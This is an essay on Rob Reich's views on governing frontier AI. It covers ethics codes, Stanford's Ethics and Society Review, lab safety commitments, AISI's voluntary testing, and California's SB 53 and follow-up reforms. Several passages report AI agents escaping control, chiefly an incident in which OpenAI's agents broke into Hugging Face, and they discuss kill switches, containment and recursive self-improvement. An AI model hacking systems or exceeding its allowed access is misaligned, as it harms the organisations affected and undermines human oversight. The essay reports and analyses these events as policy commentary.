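Computer scientists already have a code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery first adopted in 1972. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues at North Carolina State University gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas about software. Participants who were told to consider the code made much the same choices as the rest. This suggests that a better code would achieve little without penalties for breaking it, though it is not evidence against norms that carry penalties.

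Reich proposed ways to help enforce a code. Review boards would examine risky research before it starts, as they do for experiments on people. Developers would file algorithmic impact statements, modeled on the environmental studies that builders must complete, and would have to show that a system's risk of bias was minimal before using it. Outside auditors would check the results. He thought existing bodies could do some of this, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. He also cited a blog post he had co-written, which called for a review board to set norms for releasing the most general AI models. No such board currently decides what the frontier AI labs may release.

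Stanford has tried one of Reich's ideas in its Ethics and Society Review, which covers research funded by Stanford HAI. Applicants must complete the review before they receive any money. They submit a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel drawn from fields such as anthropology, history and medicine responds and may ask for changes. An ordinary review board considers only risks to the people who take part in a study, so it could approve a face-recognition project that was safe for its volunteers even if the finished system might help a government track dissidents.

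Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford evaluated the review's first year in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2021. All 26 researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 15 said it had influenced the design of their project. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to include more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

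These are good results for a light procedure, but the researchers were judging their own projects, and the study did not measure whether the review prevented any harm. The review also worked because Stanford HAI could withhold funding. A frontier lab pays for its own research, so an outside panel would need a law, or an unusually firm promise from the company, to have the same power.

By 2025 Reich had turned his attention to the conferences where AI researchers build their reputations, above all NeurIPS and ICML. He said that fewer than 10 percent of NeurIPS abstracts from 2023 and 2024 contain the word "safety" or "security", and that most papers try to make AI more capable. He called this a "terrible allocation of human talent". The figure is rough, since a paper on how to interpret a model's inner workings may help safety without using either word. But even if the search missed many such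 papers, only a minority would be about safety.

Prizes and grants can help, he said, but researchers care most about their reputations, so he urged his listeners to run for the conferences' boards. He did not want the government to give the conferences orders. NeurIPS had already begun asking authors in 2020 to discuss the broader impact of their work, and it later replaced this with a checklist. A board could go further and reject careless work, though it would have little influence over a company that does not submit its best research.

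Reich also wants the profession to admire careers in public service. He pointed out in 2022 that young lawyers compete harder for a low-paid job at the Justice Department than for a lucrative one at a corporate firm. At a 2024 staff retreat of the US AI Safety Institute, someone thanked the team for giving up industry salaries. Reich objected that they were working in a democratic government on the most consequential technology of the century, and asked who would prefer a start-up.

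Universities are the natural place to teach such attitudes. Reich argued in a 2021 Boston Review article, "Why AI Needs Academia", that they are important to the field. But AI students leave to work for the companies whose conduct he wants the profession to check.

### What is one company's promise worth?

Many companies have their own ethics codes, but Reich doubts these matter much unless the whole industry adopts them. He said in 2022 that if one company refuses to build something harmful and a competitor builds it instead, society is no better off for the first company's "gold star".

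Anthropic later used similar reasoning to explain why it dropped a unilateral commitment in February 2026. It had promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. The company now argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

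The argument is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. The public cannot rely on a promise that the company can rewrite at that point. Reich's reasoning leads to rules for the whole industry, since these would let a careful company pause without falling behind. So far, the industry has made more promises instead. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety commitments that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House in September 2026.

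### OpenAI and Anthropic as public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic also say that their legal form commits them to the public good. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not members of the public, can sue to enforce that duty.

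OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled it through the power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI said at the time that the Foundation held a stake of about 26 percent. Before the final deal, the litigator Tyler Whitmer argued in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* that turning the business into a public benefit corporation would greatly weaken the nonprofit's power to direct it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then won concessions, including a rule that the mission takes precedence over profit on questions of safety and security.

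Whether the rule works depends on the people who apply it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign's review of the first year, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who started at the US AI Safety Institute on the same day as Reich. He joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agreed deadline for adding an independent director.

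Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

Reich discussed both companies in 2026 on Pretrained, a podcast by two Stanford graduates. The episode description refers to "corporate-form gymnastics". *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the law professor Lévesque (2026), compares the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their behavior. Lévesque concludes that structure alone does not hold the companies to their missions and gives way under financial pressure, which grows as they prepare to go public. Nonprofit labs face this pressure too. The Chronicle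 of Philanthropy reports that one could have received a large sum if it had agreed to give up its nonprofit status.

### Access is not control

On the same podcast, Reich criticized how Silicon Valley talks about "democratizing AI", a phrase companies often use to mean that more people can use their products. His complaint about Mark Zuckerberg's power over Facebook applies here too, since a free chatbot could reach everyone on Earth while a few executives decide what it may say and when to replace it.

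The labs' work with charities is a practical example of this problem. In 2025 OpenAI held a "Nonprofit Jam" to teach charities to build tools with ChatGPT, and said that such partnerships would "get AI into the hands of more people". By OpenAI's count, 996 nonprofit leaders from 695 organizations took part. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads this work at Anthropic, was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute while Reich was there. Kelly (2025) says that Anthropic has worked with more than 100 organizations. She also acknowledged in Fortune that what the company learns from groups serving vulnerable people informs how it deploys AI everywhere.

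In October 2026 Stanford HAI published "Beyond Pilots and PR", a white paper by Vera Lummis, Angela Aristidou and Reich. It examines how nonprofits and frontier AI labs work together to deploy AI for social good, and recommends how to structure these partnerships so they achieve more. As the title implies, a partnership can fail by never getting past a pilot, or by helping the lab's image more than the people it is meant to serve.

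Many projects stall after a proof of concept, according to *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), and researchers struggle even to find partners willing to design and use a system with them. A model may also fail in a new setting. Tech Policy Press' *‘AI for Good’ Partnerships Can Make AI Better* describes a system for estimating cattle weight that was trained on large Western breeds. It classed healthy Kenyan cows, which are naturally lean, as undernourished, and local herders lost trust in AI tools. If herders had had a say in the design, they could have pointed this out before anyone relied on the system.

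Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that nonprofits "help build legitimacy for the right kind of AI leadership". A charity's approval is therefore valuable to a lab. Varela asks in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* whether the free services and staff that AI companies offer to nonprofits are too good to be true. Like the foundation grantees Reich joked about, a charity that runs on a lab's free software has a reason not to criticize the lab. It may also have to rebuild its work if the lab changes the product or starts charging for it.

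## What should democratic governments do about frontier AI?

Reich thinks democratic governments should learn to test the most capable AI models themselves and use the results to write binding rules. He has worked on both. From April 2024 to January 2025 he was a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models but had no power to regulate them. In 2026 he advised California, where officials now want the power to shut down dangerous models.

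At AISI he led the work with civil society, meaning nonprofits, universities, professional associations and interest groups. He explained the job in Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024). Most technical AI experts worked for the companies, and he thought a democratic government setting standards should hear from other people too.

### How voluntary testing worked

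In 2023, before AISI existed, the White House got companies building the most capable models to promise to let the government examine new ones before release. AISI then signed detailed agreements with individual companies about access to the models and the sharing of results. Its technical staff designed and ran tests for a few dangers to national security, such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself without human help. In December 2024, for example, AISI and its British counterpart published their tests of OpenAI's o1 model. It solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model.

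Reich had no part in the 2023 negotiations, but he doubted that they were difficult, because testing suited the companies. They knew how fast their models were improving and how criminals might misuse them. If a disaster happened, a company that had let the government test its models could say it had not relied only on its own tests, which might limit its liability. In March 2025 he said that, as far as he knew, no company had withdrawn.

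He also worried that companies would treat the tests as official approval. AISI's staff were "always at pains" to say that it was not a safety certification agency. A model that was useless to a bioweapons maker could still give a teenager terrible medical advice, and AISI's tests would not have caught that.

The weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can refuse it. AISI could not demand a model or delay its release. A company benefits from testing when it expects acceptable results, but if the results were bad and a competitor was about to launch, it might withhold its next model. Reich's argument about incentives explains why companies agreed to testing, but it doesn't show that testing would restrain them.

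Nongovernmental investigators also depend on the companies. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate misconduct by the company's agents. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one they were investigating.

### No statute and no budget

Congress never authorized or funded AISI, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change". In the summer of 2024 it had only 20 to 25 staff. Reich worked there on sabbatical, partly funded by a Stanford program, and joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. American law allows universities and foundations to pay people who work full-time for the federal government, an arrangement that Reich finds "rather strange".

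It is especially strange for Reich, who objects in "Just Giving" to private money buying influence over public policy. A university does little harm by lending the government a philosopher, but a foundation with strong views on AI can use similar arrangements to choose which experts a poorly funded office gets. If Congress funded the office adequately, it would not need such help.

AISI's weak legal position also meant that the next president could decide its future. Reich left on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. In March he hoped the work would continue, since the new administration had as much reason as the old one to fear bioweapons and cyberattacks. He was more worried that mass firings of recently hired federal employees would gut the office by accident.

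In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reich's hope for the testing has mostly come true. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the focus on weapons and cyberattacks. It also began to assess foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. In early 2026 it started work on standards for AI agents. But the department also made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, a role that fits poorly with Reich's efforts to hear from people outside the companies.

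### Experts and elected officials

Reich wants some public bodies to do scientific work with partial protection from partisan politics. His model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress gave it two protections that AISI lacked. Its governors serve 14-year terms, so a president cannot quickly replace them all, and it funds itself, so lawmakers cannot withhold its budget.

This may sound like the rule by technocrats that Reich rejected in "System Error". He could answer that Congress sets the Federal Reserve's goals, stable prices and maximum employment, and can change them. An AI body could likewise measure how dangerous models are and leave lawmakers to decide how much danger to accept. But the Federal Reserve also makes trade-offs. When it raises interest rates, it may sacrifice some jobs to lower inflation. Reich's comparison therefore supports a much stronger body than AISI,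 and he has not said which trade-offs its experts should make. Even the Federal Reserve's independence is under pressure. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, who challenged the decision in court.

Reich applied the same idea abroad. In November 2024 AISI helped launch an international network of such institutes with ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. A network based on democracy and human rights would exclude China, while one based on open science would admit any government that wanted to share tests of dangerous capabilities, since every country has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Reich saw good arguments for both and said a diplomat might prefer to stay vague and postpone the choice. The scientific network better fits his wish to keep expertise out of geopolitics, though China was not a member when he spoke.

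Openness is risky because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon also reveals what a weapon builder needs to know. Governments could still share their testing methods while keeping the most sensitive questions secret.

### Should democracies lag behind technology?

Reich thinks lawmakers should not regulate a technology before it has matured and spread. When a questioner in Berkeley feared that AI would change the world within five years and that the government would be unprepared, he replied that all of society was unprepared. But he also called democracy's lag behind new technology "a feature, not a bug." The European Union's AI Act supports his case for waiting. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to work out many of those rules in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared.

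The claim fits awkwardly with the complaint in "System Error" that democracy is losing a race with disruption. In 2024 Reich told Stanford Impact Labs that many people thought governments had missed their chance to contain the problems of social media in the 2010s and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. His views are consistent if he means that governments should wait until a technology is in wide use and then act promptly. By 2025 he thought AI was in roughly that wide use, and that governments were two or three years into a decade in which they could make policy.

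But how widely people use AI is a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous. A lab could lose control of a model, or use it to design a stronger one, before any customer has access. Waiting also makes a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge argued in "The Social Control of Technology" (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, change is difficult and expensive.

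GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". It presents the law as a way to ease this dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. This suggests a better version of Reich's claim, in which governments may wait before imposing strict rules but should start gathering evidence at once.

### Plans for after a catastrophe

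Reich said that policy usually changes either in small steps or suddenly, after a catastrophe. The September 11 attacks, he said, led to the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to rules for experiments on people. He told his audience, "It's perverse to wish for a catastrophe, but nevertheless, we await one", and urged people in AI safety to have ambitious laws ready for the days after it. He thought that far too few of them were working on this.

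The examples show why the drafting should start early. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not authorize the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. After journalists exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, Congress took two years to pass a law requiring the ethics review boards that Reich wants AI researchers to imitate.

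A plan written in advance could avoid the haste of 2001, but only if people outside the drafting group can debate it. Otherwise a few experts would write laws to be introduced when legislators hardly dare refuse them, and Reich objects to that kind of influence when rich donors have it.

### California's threshold problem

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employee whistleblowers but does not require outside audits. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called this a "very light-touch approach".

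In September 2026, Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, sent recommendations to the state on how to carry out the law's transparency requirements, according to Stanford HAI. The recommendations were for workshops held by the California Department of Technology, which must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, on whether to update the law's definitions.

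The most important definition is of a "frontier model", a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Davis Polk explains that computing power serves as a proxy for a model's sophistication and therefore its risk. The proxy becomes less accurate as labs find more efficient ways to train their models. A company that has trained even one frontier model remains a frontier developer under the law. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, but not with models below the threshold, however capable they are.

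The department has to weigh several conflicting aims. A computing threshold is simple, and a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will cross it. But the department must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, and if a developer keeps secret how much computing power a model took, outsiders can only estimate it.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead, in "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" (2025), that governments regulate companies according to features such as their research spending. Such rules would still cover a lab that learned to build better models with less computing power, and an accountant could check the spending figures.

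### From disclosure to control

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom decided that SB 53 was not enough. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until November 16 to consult national experts and make recommendations on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the large labs to audit them;
- having these organizations check the safety plans and risk assessments that companies must file;
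- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly;
- adding incidents in which a company loses control of its AI to those it must report.

The order also sets deadlines for carrying out two new laws on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, creates a system for certifying the verification organizations. But it does not require any lab to use one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

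Newsom chose Reich and three other advisers: Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and the law; and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. In an interview with Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*, Reich cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a sign that the dangers were no longer hypothetical. SB 53 did not cover the incident. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers its narrowness a mistake.

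Reich told Pinney that an escape-proof test environment would be only a "band-aid". He preferred to speed up the science of measuring AI and give policymakers better tools for understanding it. He also wants independent organizations to assess the models. Containment can stop an agent in one place, while good measurement could warn the government about a model before anyone uses it elsewhere. But better measurement depends partly on better containment, because testers who try to provoke dangerous behavior need a secure place to work. Measurement also achieves little unless someone can act on the results.

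The agency's report, published on November 18, recommends giving the state that power. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its recommendations. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check companies' work during training, development and release. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The agency consulted Reich and the others but wrote the report itself, so he may not agree with every recommendation. But the recommendations would fix the main weakness of AISI, because companies could no longer refuse to take part.

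Several of these ideas came from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut down the most powerful models. Reich's advice to keep plans ready therefore worked fairly well in California, where a frightening incident short of a catastrophe revived the plans.

The shutdown power is the hardest to design. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, or when using it would be justified. Cutting off a model that hospitals rely on could endanger people, and the switch might not reach stolen copies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action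 in January* (2026).

In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) argues that even AI laws passed quickly become outdated almost immediately. An agency that can revise its standards without a new law would help, but it still has to get started. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), four lawmakers have already drafted bills, and Newsom planned a second order so that agencies could begin preparing before any of the bills passed.

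### Who should make the rules?

Reich defends state action by calling the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". It fits frontier AI badly. California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to Newsom's order, and if the state shut down one of their models, users in Ohio could lose it too, though they did not elect California's officials. Reich has a good reply available as long as Congress has not acted: Ohioans did not elect the companies' executives either, and Congress can replace California's rules with national ones.

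The Trump administration does not want states to regulate AI themselves. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement in California. The state could therefore spend years defending its new powers while the labs continue under voluntary rules.

Other critics distrust regulation that the labs support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The next month David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

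SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they do not protect large labs from small rivals. Under the November recommendations, the state, not the industry, would set the standards. Labs could still capture their regulators in less visible ways, because the state will need information and expertise that mostly the labs have. Companies also hire the officials who oversee them, as Anthropic did with AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly. Giving the regulator an independent budget and staff, like the Federal Reserve's, would reduce this danger.

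### Should AI development slow down?

Reich has been clearer about who should control AI than about how fast it should advance. At a September 2026 panel on whether AI can be slowed down, he said there was "genuine cause for concern", according to Stanford HAI. The speakers' proposals included independent testing, public oversight and more research on how AI behaves.

On November 9, Reich interviewed Jacob Coxon before an audience of about 200 at Stanford. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that September over the risks of AI. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon wanted governments to force a slowdown. Coxon proposed limiting the training of new models to 5 percent of AI computing power, with an international agency monitoring chips to enforce the limit.

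In Grayson's account, Reich mainly asked questions, including whether the world was on the brink of an "intelligence explosion". When Coxon called political activism "kind of cringe", Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve all the problems. Coxon said that ideally he would, but that activism seemed necessary. The exchange recalls the Silicon Valley dinner in "System Error", where people who wanted science to go faster expressed a similar wish for a benevolent technocrat. Reich seems to care at least as much about whether the public can hold the people who set the pace to account as about the pace itself.

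Coxon told students with technical skills that they had about a year to contribute before AI took over the work of improving itself. California has until January 2028 to certify its first verification organizations, according to The Next Web. If Coxon is right, that would be too late, and the state would need its proposed power to limit self-improving AI well before then.
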